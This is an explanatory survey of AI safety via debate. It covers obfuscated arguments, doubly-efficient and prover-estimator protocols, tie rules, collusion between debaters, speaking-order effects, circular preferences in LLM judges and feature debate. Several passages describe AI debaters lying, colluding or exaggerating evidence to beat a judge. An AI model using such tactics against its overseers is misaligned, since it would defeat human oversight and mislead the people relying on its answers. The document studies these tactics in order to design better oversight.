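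Obfuscated lies would also matter less if true answers usually had short, robust arguments. The judge could then demand such an argument and reject everything else. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics, and could have made their arguments more robust by drawing on independent lines of evidence. But she also thinks exceptions are easy to find. One, which she credits to Christiano, is a system that has learned to translate a language without any translated examples. It may interpret a sentence correctly without having a short argument for its interpretation.

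Later experiments haven't settled how common the problem is. Irving said in 2025 that most experiments since the 2020 report had too little statistical power to detect it. Barnes favours experiments in which well-trained judges study each debate closely, and would test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

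Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, proposed a way to measure how often robust arguments exist. Two debaters argue over whether a textbook proof uses a particular theorem, and only they can see the proof, not the judge. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics won't settle the question. The honest debater has to persuade the judge that one proof is the more natural choice for a textbook, and Pfau says it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

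## Debate rules that move the burden of proof

If Bob has to show the flaw, Alice can win with an obfuscated argument. But if Alice has to rule out every flaw, she loses honest debates whose arguments are too long for the judge to check. Three later protocols avoid both problems by changing what each debater has to show.

Buhl and colleagues set two requirements for a debate protocol. The honesty requirement is that when both debaters play their best strategies, neither could earn more with a dishonest answer. The efficiency requirement is that this also holds for debaters with realistic computing power, so that training could reach those strategies. Theorem 1 meets only the honesty requirement, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

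A proof that efficient strategies exist doesn't show that training will find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on one of the three protocols and saw no progress towards the predicted equilibrium, though they don't think this refutes the theory.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, Alice writes out her argument in full, down to steps that a person could check. Bob reads all of it and names one step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and Alice wins if it is right.

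One example of doubly-efficient debate involves a contract written by a language model. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage has to be right, but having an expert read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. In the debate, Alice justifies every passage, Bob picks one, and the expert reads only that.

The honest side needs only a little more computation than solving the problem takes, and it wins even against a liar with unlimited computing power. If people always judge the same step the same way, the honest side wins every time, so a true opening has a value of 1 and a false one has a value of 0.

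People's judgements often vary, so a second version has Alice state probabilities. Suppose she is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because she expects three quarters of people to find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time. The proof assumes that small shifts in people's judgements have only a limited effect on the final result, and the number of people the judge must ask grows with the square of that effect.

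Requiring Alice to write out her whole argument prevents the obfuscated argument about RSA-2048. To defend the false claim that the number has no smaller prime factors, she would have to rule out more than 10<sup>300</sup> possible factors. If she only divides these into large ranges, Bob can point to a range she hasn't justified. To defend the true answer, that the number does have smaller prime factors, she only has to write out a primality test and the proof that it works.

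But the same rule limits which questions the debate can settle. Theorem 1 also covers questions whose full arguments are exponentially long, because its debaters explore only one path. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side has to produce or read the whole argument, so the debater's limited computing power restricts how long the argument can be. The debaters have to go through every step of a million-step argument, even though the judge checks only one.

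A true "no" may also be harder to support than a true "yes". A single working plan shows that a plan exists, but there may be no short argument that no plan exists. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* deals with this by considering only questions where the true answer has a checkable argument, whether that answer is yes or no.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate lets Alice return to opening up one path at a time. Bob estimates how likely each of her claims is to be true instead of having to find her mistake. Alice then has to find a mistake in his estimates. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare Bob's position to that of someone reviewing code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The reviewer may be sure that the code has bugs without being able to say where.

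*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the moves:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims.
4. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
5. The judge draws one combination at random from Bob's estimates and works out whether the claim would then be true. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains points. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
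6. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 with Bob's estimate for that subclaim.
7. At the bottom level, a person judges the last claim, and Alice gains or loses points according to how far Bob's estimate was off and whether she named the right direction.

Alice also gets a small starting reward if a random draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. Bob loses whatever she gains. In this game, the value of an opening is Alice's expected score rather than her chance of winning.

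An obfuscated argument might split a false claim in two twenty times, so that exactly one of about a million claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob says the original claim has no chance of being true, so Alice gets no starting reward. He then says that exactly one of her two subclaims is false, with each equally likely, so whichever she picks has a 50% chance of being true. He gives her choice a 75% chance of being true after the second split and 87.5% after the third. After twenty splits, he gives the last claim about a one-in-a-million chance of being false.

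Bob's estimates agree with each other at every level, so Alice can't expect to gain from step 5. If she says that his last estimate is too low, her average gain is zero, because she almost always gains about a millionth of a point but loses nearly a whole point about once in a million debates. Knowing that her argument has a flaw doesn't help her because she doesn't know where it is.

### Stable arguments

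Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose she correctly says that all 500 passages of a contract are right. Bob says that one is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each passage a 99.8% chance of being right. His estimates are consistent with his lie, and each is off by only 0.2 percentage points. Alice can pick any passage and correctly say that his estimate is too low, but she gains only 0.002 points.

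*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* therefore guarantees a reward for honesty only if Alice's argument is stable. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the following holds:

If each subclaim's value is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

The errors may be correlated, for example when Bob says that exactly one passage is wrong. The contract has ρ = 500 because a 0.2% chance of error in each passage can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. A claim that most of six papers support an assumption has ρ = 4 if four of them do. Bob has to cast doubt on one of those four to reverse the claim, so even if he spreads the doubt evenly, he is off by 25 percentage points on each.

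The original version of the paper defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others, which led to an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error by using the definition above.

The points available grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that Alice can later recover any points she lost to an earlier lie by Bob. With one split and ρ = 4, the starting reward is worth up to 1/16, step 5 up to 1/4 and the final judgement up to 1. The table shows Alice's expected scores when four of the six papers support the assumption.

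| Alice's answer | Bob's estimates | Starting reward | Step 5 | Final judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Accurate throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | **1/16** |
| True | 0%, then 75% for each supporting paper | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | **1/4** |
| True | 0%, then accurate | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | **1/4** |
| False | Accurate throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

If Bob denies a true answer, he must either keep lying until the judge exposes him or contradict himself by switching to the truth. Either way, he loses more than he gained on the starting reward. So if Alice is honest, Bob's best reply is to be accurate, and she scores 1/16. She scores nothing if she lies, so she does better to open with the truth.

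With *d* levels of splitting, an honest Alice scores at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. She must also know the answer to every subclaim that might come up. Her lead over a liar shrinks as the number of levels grows. In the twenty-level argument above, where each split has ρ = 2, a true answer would score only about one two-millionth of a point.

Bob's estimates only have to be accurate enough that Alice can't reliably tell which way they are wrong. The proof constructs them by starting from a uniform guess, then repeatedly looking for a way Alice could exploit the estimates and correcting them. A limited number of corrections is enough, so Bob doesn't need vastly more computation than Alice. However, nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction requires knowing the true answers. The bound on Bob's computation also rises eightfold for each extra subclaim in a split, so the splits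 have to be small.

### Objecting that the argument is too fragile

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers have to imply the claim. Bob can win immediately by showing that the split is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer about it in the same way. At the bottom level, a person checks her last answer.

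In the earlier example, Alice falsely claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption. If she says that two thirds do, one random check catches her with probability at least 1/4. If she says that 50 out of 99 do, she may have misdescribed only one paper, so a random check might catch her only one time in 50. But Bob can now object that a single error would overturn her conclusion. He doesn't need to know whether she made an error, because the objection depends only on the numbers she gave.

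To measure how sensitive Alice's conclusion is to errors, Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims under this rule, and it equals ρ in the definition of stability. It is 4 when Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her and 50 when she says that 50 out of 99 do. Alice loses if the sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit.

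Bob also uses the weights to decide how often to check each subclaim. Suppose Alice's conclusion requires that her definition of the assumption is correct and that most of the papers support it. She says two thirds of them do. Bob gives the definition a weight of 1 and the papers she lists as supporting a total weight of 4, so the sensitivity is 5. He checks the definition one time in five and a random paper from her list the rest of the time. If the definition is wrong, he catches Alice with probability 1/5. If a quarter of the papers on her list don't support the assumption, he catches her with probability 4/5 × 1/4, which is also 1/5.

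If Alice's claim is false and the sensitivity is at most ρ, Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. He must do this at every level to catch her, so his chance of success over *d* levels is at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>. An honest Alice with a suitable argument always wins, so Bob can repeat the debate until a lying Alice would almost certainly be caught. Li and colleagues show that a number of repetitions proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup> log *n* is enough, where *n* is the length of the question.

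For example, with a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and 293 debates catch it with probability 99%. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full tree has almost a million claims at the bottom.

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that relies on asking people for judgements needs a number of them at least proportional to ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. In the example, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgements. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has Bob's honest help. The proof treats human judgement as a black box: the checker can ask people questions but can't examine how they arrive at their answers. Li and colleagues conclude that a substantially better protocol would have to drop this assumption.

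### What each protocol guarantees

The three protocols give different guarantees about Alice's opening, provided that her true answers have arguments of the kind each one accepts.

| Protocol | What Alice has to provide | How Bob answers a lie | Where honesty is best | Does his strategy depend on hers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Every step of her argument | Names a faulty step | On each question | No |
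| Prover-estimator debate | A stable split at each level | Gives estimates she can't exploit | On all but a small fraction of questions | Yes |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | A split within the sensitivity limit at each level | Objects to the sensitivity or checks a random subclaim | On each question | No |

In prover-estimator debate, Bob limits only Alice's average score over a range of questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that she answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly at equilibrium if two conditions, stability and her ability to answer the subclaims, each fail on at most ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of the questions. With one split (*d* = 1), ρ = 4 and ε = 1%, more than 95% of her answers are right if each condition fails on at most one question in 1,600. The conditions are this strict because an honest Alice gains so little on each question that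 a few large losses could cancel her advantage.

In Li and colleagues' protocol, if Alice gives a false answer to any question, she loses the debate on that question with probability at least ρ<sup>−*d*</sup>.

The protocols also differ in how Bob has to prepare. The prover-estimator theorem is about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses the best reply to it. Suppose Alice has been equally likely to hide a false claim in either half of her argument, so Bob gives each half a 50% chance of being true. If she starts hiding it in the left half 90% of the time, she can gain by saying that his estimate for the right half is too low, so Bob needs new estimates.

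In Li and colleagues' protocol, honest play is a dominant strategy, and Bob follows the same instructions for weighing and sampling subclaims whichever Alice he faces. Random checks catch almost every lie after enough repetitions, though Bob can catch Alice sooner if he knows which paper she has misdescribed and chooses it. Doubly-efficient debate also gives the honest side a fixed strategy, but finding the faulty step may require reading an enormous argument.

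### True answers with fragile arguments

The contract example shows the limits of these guarantees. Doubly-efficient debate can handle the contract if people judge each passage consistently, because Bob can read all 500 passages and name a faulty one. But under Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice who lists all 500 passages as subclaims loses as soon as Bob objects to the sensitivity, unless the limit is at least 500.

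She could avoid the objection by splitting the contract in half nine times. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but the chance of catching a lie over nine levels may be as low as 1 in 512 (2<sup>9</sup>). At that rate, the judge would need about 2,400 debates to catch a single bad passage with 99% probability, which is more work than reading the whole contract. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes similarly wrote that an argument has to be both stable and compact, and that the two trade off against each other. She doesn't think prover-estimator debate solves the examples that led her to describe obfuscated arguments.

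Removing the opponent doesn't avoid the problem. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show how a single AI system can prove its work to a checker when a few wrong human judgements wouldn't change the result, but they note that no such method works for all computations.

Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving say she always can if the claims at the bottom of the argument have enough independent evidence behind them, because the argument can then rely on majority votes. But the judge needs some reason to believe the evidence is independent. Irving adds that Alice must know how to answer the new claims, since otherwise mathematical tricks could create any amount of supposed evidence.

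*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests treating precise and fuzzy claims separately. Software could check mathematical proofs, where every step matters, and debate could handle conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A contract doesn't fit neatly into either group, because every passage matters and people have to judge what each one means.

When the true answer has only a fragile argument, the theorems no longer establish which answer Alice will choose. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, the sensitivity limit is 4, and a person can check each paper directly. The table compares Alice's options in a single debate under Li and colleagues' rules.

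| Alice's opening | Her supporting claim | Papers misdescribed | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers support it (true) | 50 support it | 0 | 0% |
| Most papers support it (true) | 66 support it | 16 | 75.8% |
| Most papers don't support it (false) | 66 don't support it | 17 | 74.2% |

If Alice is completely honest, she is certain to lose. Her best option is to open with the true answer and exaggerate the evidence, because 66 is the smallest number that keeps the sensitivity within the limit. Her best false opening does almost as well, and its value is lower only because it requires her to misdescribe one more paper. If some papers were easier to misdescribe than others, the false opening could have the higher value.

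Buhl and colleagues regard prover-estimator debate as safe in such cases because it returns no answer when the argument is unstable. But rejecting Alice's argument doesn't make her opening true, and in the 2018 proposal the user sees only the opening, so someone has to notice that the debate has failed. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests checking Alice's average score after training, which falls below a known threshold if she lacks stable arguments that she can defend. A low score can warn developers about a range of questions, but it doesn't identify which answers are false. In doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep using Bob after training, and users trust Alice's answer only if he doesn't point out a flaw.

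## Identical answers, draws and who answers first

Suppose Alice correctly says that there are six primes below 16, and Bob knows she is right. He can give the same answer or one he knows is wrong. The 2018 rules let debaters give the same answer. Irving and colleagues count this as a strength of debate, because a debater whose opponent has given the true answer doesn't have to lie. But the judge still has to name one winner, and the rules don't include a way to choose between two identical answers.

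The tie rule determines whether Bob agrees with Alice or lies, and a bad rule can remove Alice's reason to tell the truth.

### Three tie rules

Suppose a question has one true answer, and it beats any lie 80% of the time, whichever debater gives it. The table shows what each of Alice's openings is worth if Bob hears her answer before giving his own.

| Who wins when the answers match | Value of the true opening | Value of a false opening | Bob's best reply to the truth |
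|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.8 | At most 0.2 | A lie |
| A coin decides | 0.5 | At most 0.2 | The same answer |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | The same answer |

If Alice wins ties, Bob always loses if he agrees with a true answer, so he lies and wins 20% of the time. If a coin decides ties, agreeing gives him a 50% chance, which is better than any lie would. Under both rules, he answers a false opening with the truth and wins 80% of the time. If Bob wins ties, he can win by repeating whatever Alice says, so all her openings lose and a true one gives her no advantage.

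As before, a tie only has to give Alice a better chance of winning than lying to a truthful Bob would, which here means more than 0.2. In the prime-counting debate, where every wrong count loses, any chance above zero would be enough.

When Alice wins ties, Bob has to lie only if the question has a single true answer. If there are several, he can give a different true one. He can also reword hers, for example by answering "half a dozen" when she has said "six". If the judge treats the two as different answers, Bob wins about half the time, so Alice's true opening is worth about 0.5, which is still more than she could get by lying.

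### Every optimal opening or only some

In its strict form, the claim that Alice's best opening is true means that every optimal opening is true. In its weak form, it means that at least one optimal opening is true, though a false one may be just as good.

In the example, the strict form holds if Alice wins ties or a coin flip decides them. If Bob wins ties, only the weak form holds, and it is barely informative because every opening is optimal.

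The weak form isn't enough for a user, since an optimal Alice could still answer every question falsely. Kovařík and Carey use the strict form as their standard, and so does *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, except that it allows errors on a few questions. Shah's proof that an honest Alice always wins establishes only the weak form unless someone also shows that she would lose if she lied.

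Of the three tie rules, only the coin flip also leads both debaters to tell the truth in every equilibrium, which is Irving and colleagues' broader hope. If Alice wins ties, Bob lies whenever she tells the truth, and if Bob wins ties, he repeats her lies.

### What agreement does to feedback

In the comments on Demski's question about judging debates, Kosoy suggested flipping a coin when the answers are the same, and expected both debaters to answer honestly in equilibrium. Demski replied that two identical answers would give the debaters nothing to learn from, so training might stall before they had found a good answer. He preferred to let the first player win ties, which was how he had always understood debate to work. The best option for Bob, the second player, would then be a plausible lie, and the judge would always have a disagreement to settle. Demski wasn't fully satisfied with this,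 because the judge would learn to distrust Bob.

Kosoy answered that a tie only means a reward of zero on a scale from −1 to 1, so the debaters would still have a reason to look for winning answers. If both say Alaska, for example, either could do better by switching to Bali. But Kosoy accepted that debaters who agree have no incentive to find flaws in each other's answers, so such a debate may provide less feedback.

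Kovařík favoured letting Bob give the same answer and calling the result a draw by default. If a draw is worth half a win, this gives the same incentives as a coin flip. He thought it might have better equilibria but wouldn't give a very good training signal.

Shah proposed discarding debates in which the answers match, then asking the debaters to answer again or moving on to a new question. If Alice always told the truth, Bob could disagree only by lying, and she would win 80% of the remaining debates. If she always lied, Bob could tell the truth, and she would win only 20%. She would therefore have the same reason to be truthful as when she wins ties. But if both debaters always gave the true answer, no debate would take place.

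Shah thought training was probably finished if almost all the answers matched. Demski was less sure, because the two debaters are usually copies of the same network and might agree on a bad answer from the start. Moving on to a new question would then leave the bad answer in place. Asking the same question again might take a great many attempts, especially if the right answer was rare or the debaters weren't yet good at defending it.

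Kenton and colleagues in effect let Alice win ties. Their Bob gives no answer of his own, and his reward is 1 minus hers, so he gains nothing by convincing the judge that she is right. When his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, he often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and he learned to object to minor details, as did a Bob told to attack. In preliminary runs that allowed draws, debate did no better than training Alice without an opponent.

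Designers can also prevent ties by assigning the answers, as Barnes and colleagues did in their physics debates. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debates over two-choice questions in which each debater argues for an assigned answer. These debates can test whether the true side wins, but the rules can't encourage debaters to open with a true answer, because the debaters don't choose their answers. Demski also relayed Misha Yagudin's objection that two-choice questions are rarely as simple as they look, and that the most useful answer is often "it depends" or "both are wrong".

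Demski credited Scott Garrabrant with proposing that the debaters defend claims about entirely different questions, which would make a tie very unlikely. The judge would decide who had argued better. Since the debaters wouldn't learn to answer questions, a user who wanted a rocket would have to ask the system to defend a claim such as "I will build it by following the first suggestion you make." Shah thought the debaters would still have a reason to find each other's flaws, but that a judge can compare two answers more easily when they address the same question.

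### A third debater

Sharing the reward between debaters who agree works differently when there are more than two debaters. In Sornwanee's model, the debaters answer in turn, and the user picks one at random from those who gave the winning answer. With two debaters, both tell the truth if the truth is easier to support, but adding a third debater can reverse this.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the truth is only slightly easier to support, and that each debater slightly prefers the user to be wrong. With three debaters, whichever answer has two supporters wins, because two debaters present more evidence than one. The analysis works back from the third debater:

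1. If the first two disagree, the third can join either side and have a 1/2 chance of being picked. The slight preference for a wrong answer tips the third towards the lie.
2. If the first tells the truth, the second therefore does better to lie. The third will join in, and the second's chance of being picked is 1/2 instead of the 1/3 it would be if all three agreed.
3. So the first has no chance after telling the truth. After a lie, the other two agree, and the first has a 1/3 chance.

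All three debaters lie. Sornwanee proves that, under these conditions, all the debaters lie when their number is odd and tell the truth when it is even. If they slightly prefer the user to be right, they also tell the truth when their number is odd.

### Rewarding or punishing agreement

Irving and colleagues reject rewarding both debaters when they agree on an honest answer, because the debaters might collude. Nobody can define honesty in advance, so the judge can reward only what looks honest, which includes lies that are consistent with each other. Kovařík and Carey describe the incentive a shared reward creates as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

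In the example, a win is worth 1, and Bob wins 80% of the time when he contradicts a lie, so he averages 0.8. If both debaters receive 1 for agreeing, Bob does better to support the lie, and Alice gets as much from lying as from telling the truth. If a coin flip instead decides the winner when they agree, Bob averages only 0.5 by agreeing, so he still does better to contradict the lie.

Any reward for agreeing between 0.5 and 0.8 would also give Bob a reason to expose this lie. But to choose one, a designer would have to know how often such attempts succeed, and for a subtle lie the rate might be barely above 50%. An even split works without this knowledge whenever the truth beats the lie more than half the time.

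The critic in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* may agree with the answer under discussion, and both debaters can win or lose. The experiments measured how well the judge labelled answers and didn't train the debaters on its verdicts, so the debaters had no chance to learn to collude.

Punishing agreement causes a different problem if the debaters answer at the same time. Demski pointed out that a rule that pushes the answers apart without favouring either debater pushes both debaters away from the best answer. Suppose there is one true answer and one lie, a liar beats a truthful debater one time in five, and both debaters get nothing if their answers match. Two truthful debaters would then get nothing, so either could do better by lying. If both use the same strategy, at equilibrium each tells the truth 80% of the time.

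### Answering at the same time

Kovařík and Carey have the debaters choose their answers simultaneously and then decide at random who argues first. This treats the debaters alike, so if they choose the same answer, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives invented chances that Alice wins when there is one true answer and two lies.

| Alice's answer | Bob tells the truth | Bob tells lie A | Bob tells lie B |
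|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Lie A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Lie B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Because the game is symmetric, each debater can guarantee at least an even chance, and an optimal strategy has to do so against every answer. Only a debater who always tells the truth does this. If Alice told lie A one time in ten and the truth otherwise, she would win only 47% of the time against a truthful Bob. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to tell the truth. Lie A would do better than the truth against lie B, but an optimal Bob never tells lie B.

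Suppose the judge can't tell lie A from the truth, so each beats the other half the time. Either answer, or any mixture of the two, then guarantees an even chance of winning, so only the weak form of the claim holds. A different tie rule wouldn't restore the strict form. Even if Alice answered first and won ties, Bob could reply to the truth with lie A and to lie A with the truth, making both openings worth 0.5. If Bob occasionally told lie B by mistake, Alice would do better with lie A than with the truth.

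### When the judge's preferences run in a circle

The truth may also beat one lie and lose to another. Suppose the truth beats lie A, lie A beats lie B, and lie B beats the truth, each 80% of the time. If Alice answers first, Bob can choose the answer that beats hers, as in the earlier circle of vacation destinations, so every opening gives her a 20% chance of winning. He has no reason to copy her, so a rule that awards her ties doesn't help. If the debaters answer simultaneously, each has to choose at random to avoid being predictable, and they tell the truth only a third of the time.

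Answering in turn can produce more truth than answering simultaneously. Suppose that lie B beats the truth only 55% of the time and the other figures stay at 80%. If Alice answers first, the truth wins 45% of the time against Bob's best reply, and either lie wins 20%. She therefore always tells the truth, although she will usually lose. If the debaters answer simultaneously, Bob could exploit an Alice who always told the truth by telling lie B. At equilibrium, each debater tells the truth six times in thirteen, lie B six times and lie A once.

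AI judges have circular preferences when they compare written answers in pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tests for them by having a judge compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes the problem as pervasive, and *ELSPR* (2025) reports that it was significant in GPT-4 and that changing the prompt helped only a little. Stronger judges may be more consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer circular preferences with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

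A judge who gives each answer a single score, without looking at the other answer, can't produce a circle. But in a debate, the score for Alaska may depend on whether Bob is arguing for Bali or Hawaii, so circles are possible again. These studies had judges compare finished answers, so they don't show how often circles remain when the answers are debated.

### Correcting for speaking order

Even if the debaters are equally able, one may gain an advantage from speaking first or last. Irving and colleagues note that experiments can measure this, and suggest three remedies:

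- **Simultaneous moves.** Both debaters make each statement at the same time, having seen only the earlier statements. Neither has the last word, but the game may be noisier and harder to learn, and optimal play may involve choosing at random, as in matching pennies.
- **Two games.** The debaters argue the question twice, swapping roles, and the judge decides who did better overall. This gives the judge twice as much to read and assess.
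- **A points handicap.** In Go, the second player receives 6.5 extra points to make up for moving second. A debate could do the same if the judge gave scores instead of just naming a winner, though Irving and colleagues aren't sure how to ask for such scores.

The size of the handicap also determines who wins ties. Suppose a true answer earns 10 points more than a false one, the last speaker gets 15 extra points, and Bob speaks last. The table shows who wins with different handicaps in Alice's favour.

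| Alice's handicap | Both tell the truth | Only Alice tells the truth | Only Bob tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bob | Bob | Bob |
| 10 | Bob | Alice | Bob |
| 15 | Draw | Alice | Bob |
| 20 | Alice | Alice | Bob |
| 30 | Alice | Alice | Alice |

If Alice gets a handicap of 10 points, the truth beats a lie whoever tells it, but she loses with any opening. Bob can answer a lie with the truth, or copy a true answer and win because he speaks last. With 15 or 20 points, her true opening does better than any lie. With 30, she wins whatever she says. A designer who is unsure of the right handicap should therefore err slightly in Alice's favour.

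A debate can be fair to both debaters and still be inaccurate. Kovařík and Carey model debates about a number between 0 and 1, in which the debaters take turns revealing facts and score points for being closer than the opponent to the judge's final estimate. Suppose that, with the best arguments on both sides, the estimate ends at 0.4 or 0.6 depending on who argues last. If the speaking order is random, every answer from 0.4 to 0.6 is optimal. The strict form then fails even if the true answer is 0.5, and the weak form also fails if the true answer is 0.9.

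If both debaters choose their answers simultaneously and the same one always argues last, the last debater's best strategy is to flip a coin between 0.4 and 0.6. The first debater can give any answers in the range that average 0.5. So when the truth is 0.5, only the first debater might give it.

Kovařík and Carey therefore recommend measuring the last speaker's advantage as a warning sign, even though randomising the order would make the debate fair. In this example, the last speaker can move the estimate by 0.2, so at least one optimal answer must be wrong by 0.1 or more, whatever the true value is. When each fact counts as independent evidence, the order doesn't matter and only one answer is optimal, but that answer may still be wrong if the debate ends before the debaters reveal everything relevant.

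## How often the true answer wins in computed and measured debates

Most of the tables so far have used invented chances of winning. Researchers can calculate which answers are optimal for one simple kind of debate, and they have measured how often the true answer wins in a few others.

### A debate about hidden facts

Kovařík and Carey call their simple model "feature debate". It is the model behind the earlier example in which every answer from 0.4 to 0.6 was optimal. The world is a long list of facts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number that depends on some of them. In the simplest case every fact is either true (1) or false (0), and so is the answer. The debate goes as follows:

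1. Both debaters see all the facts. Each chooses an answer between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's.
2. A coin decides who speaks first. The debaters then take turns revealing facts until each has revealed *N* of them.
3. The judge takes the revealed facts as given and averages the answer over everything the hidden facts might be.
4. Each debater's score is the opponent's distance from the judge's estimate minus its own distance.

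Kovařík and Carey don't let the debaters lie about facts, because the judge can check one fact per debate, so a debater could always expose an opponent's lie. But the debaters choose which facts to reveal, and they may use up their turns on facts irrelevant to the question.

Once the answers are fixed, the debater with the higher answer tries to raise the judge's estimate and the other tries to lower it. Let L be the final estimate under optimal play when the debater with the higher answer speaks first, and H the estimate when that debater speaks second. H is never below L, because speaking second is never a disadvantage in this game. The optimal answers are exactly the numbers from L to H, by Lemma 8 of the paper.

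The reason is that the coin makes L and H equally likely to be the judge's final estimate, so each debater does best with an answer that has the smallest average distance from the two. If L is 0.4 and H is 0.6, every answer from 0.4 to 0.6 is 0.1 away on average, while an answer of 0.8 is 0.3 away.

Every optimal answer is therefore true only if L and H both equal the true answer. Kovařík and Carey prove that they do whenever the question depends on at most *N* facts, because either debater can then reveal all the relevant facts alone, and the opponent can't hide them from the judge.

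### Questions that need too many facts

Suppose the question is whether ten facts are all true, and each debater may reveal only two of them. The judge initially thinks each fact is as likely to be true as false, independently of the others. All ten are in fact true, so the right answer is 1.

The debater arguing for yes reveals two of the ten facts. The debater arguing for no can't find a false one, so he reveals two facts about something else. The judge still doesn't know eight of the facts and puts the chance that all of them are true at 2<sup>−8</sup>, or about 0.4%. The speaking order makes no difference, so L and H are both 0.4%. This is the only optimal answer, and it beats the true answer.

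| Facts each debater reveals | Only optimal answer when all ten facts are true |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 25% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 10 | 100% |

The last missing fact can matter even more than the table suggests. If the judge had given each fact only a 1% chance of being true, the optimal answer would still be 1% with nine facts revealed. In the extreme, according to Kovařík and Carey's Proposition 10, the optimal answer can be as wrong as possible when a question depends on just one more fact than each debater can reveal.

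The answer to the question about ten facts is yes only if all ten are true, so a single false fact proves that it is no. The judge expects all ten to be true in only 1 of 1,024 cases. In the other 1,023, the debater arguing for no reveals a false fact and the estimate correctly drops to 0, so the debate rarely goes wrong.

Debate fails much more often on parity questions, which ask whether an odd number of statements are true. Suppose there are two statements and each debater can reveal one fact. Learning whether one statement is true doesn't help the judge, whose estimate stays at one half unless both are revealed. The debater who would lose if both were revealed therefore reveals something irrelevant. One half is then the only optimal answer in every case, although the true answer is always 0 or 1.

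### What the judge could learn from Bob's silence

The judge in these examples ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing which facts to reveal, as Kovařík and Carey say in a footnote, and treats the facts as though nobody had selected them. A judge who considered those reasons would get the question about ten facts right.

Suppose Alice answers yes and Bob answers no. Bob knows all ten facts, needs only one false fact to win, and has two turns to reveal it. If he spends both turns on something irrelevant, the judge can conclude that he had no false fact to show. The estimate then rises to 1, and Alice wins with the true answer. If one of the facts is false, Bob reveals it and wins, so Alice can't win with a false yes. This works even if each debater reveals only one fact. The judge makes the same inference in the prime-counting debate when Bob leaves a count undisputed.

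The same approach also determines the parity of two facts. The judge can expect the first speaker to reveal one fact and the second speaker to reveal the other. A second speaker who declines must have seen that the remaining fact would hurt their case, so they lose. A first speaker who reveals neither fact also loses.

But silence is informative only if a debater with a winning reply has room to give it. Suppose the question is whether at least six of the ten facts are true, and each debater again reveals two. If eight are true, the answer is yes, and Alice can show two true facts and Bob two false ones. If five are true, the answer is no, but they can still show the same number of each. Bob can reply in both cases, so the judge can't learn the answer from his silence.

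Bob can also use up Alice's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe questions with an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely fix, such as a passport that won't arrive in time and an expedited service that solves this. Suppose Alice's answer depends on three facts and she has three turns. Bob truthfully reveals a problem, and the judge's estimate drops to 0. Alice has to spend a turn revealing the fix, which leaves her two turns for three facts. In a harder version of the question, Alice needs several turns to resolve each problem Bob reveals.

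### How much the last speaker can gain

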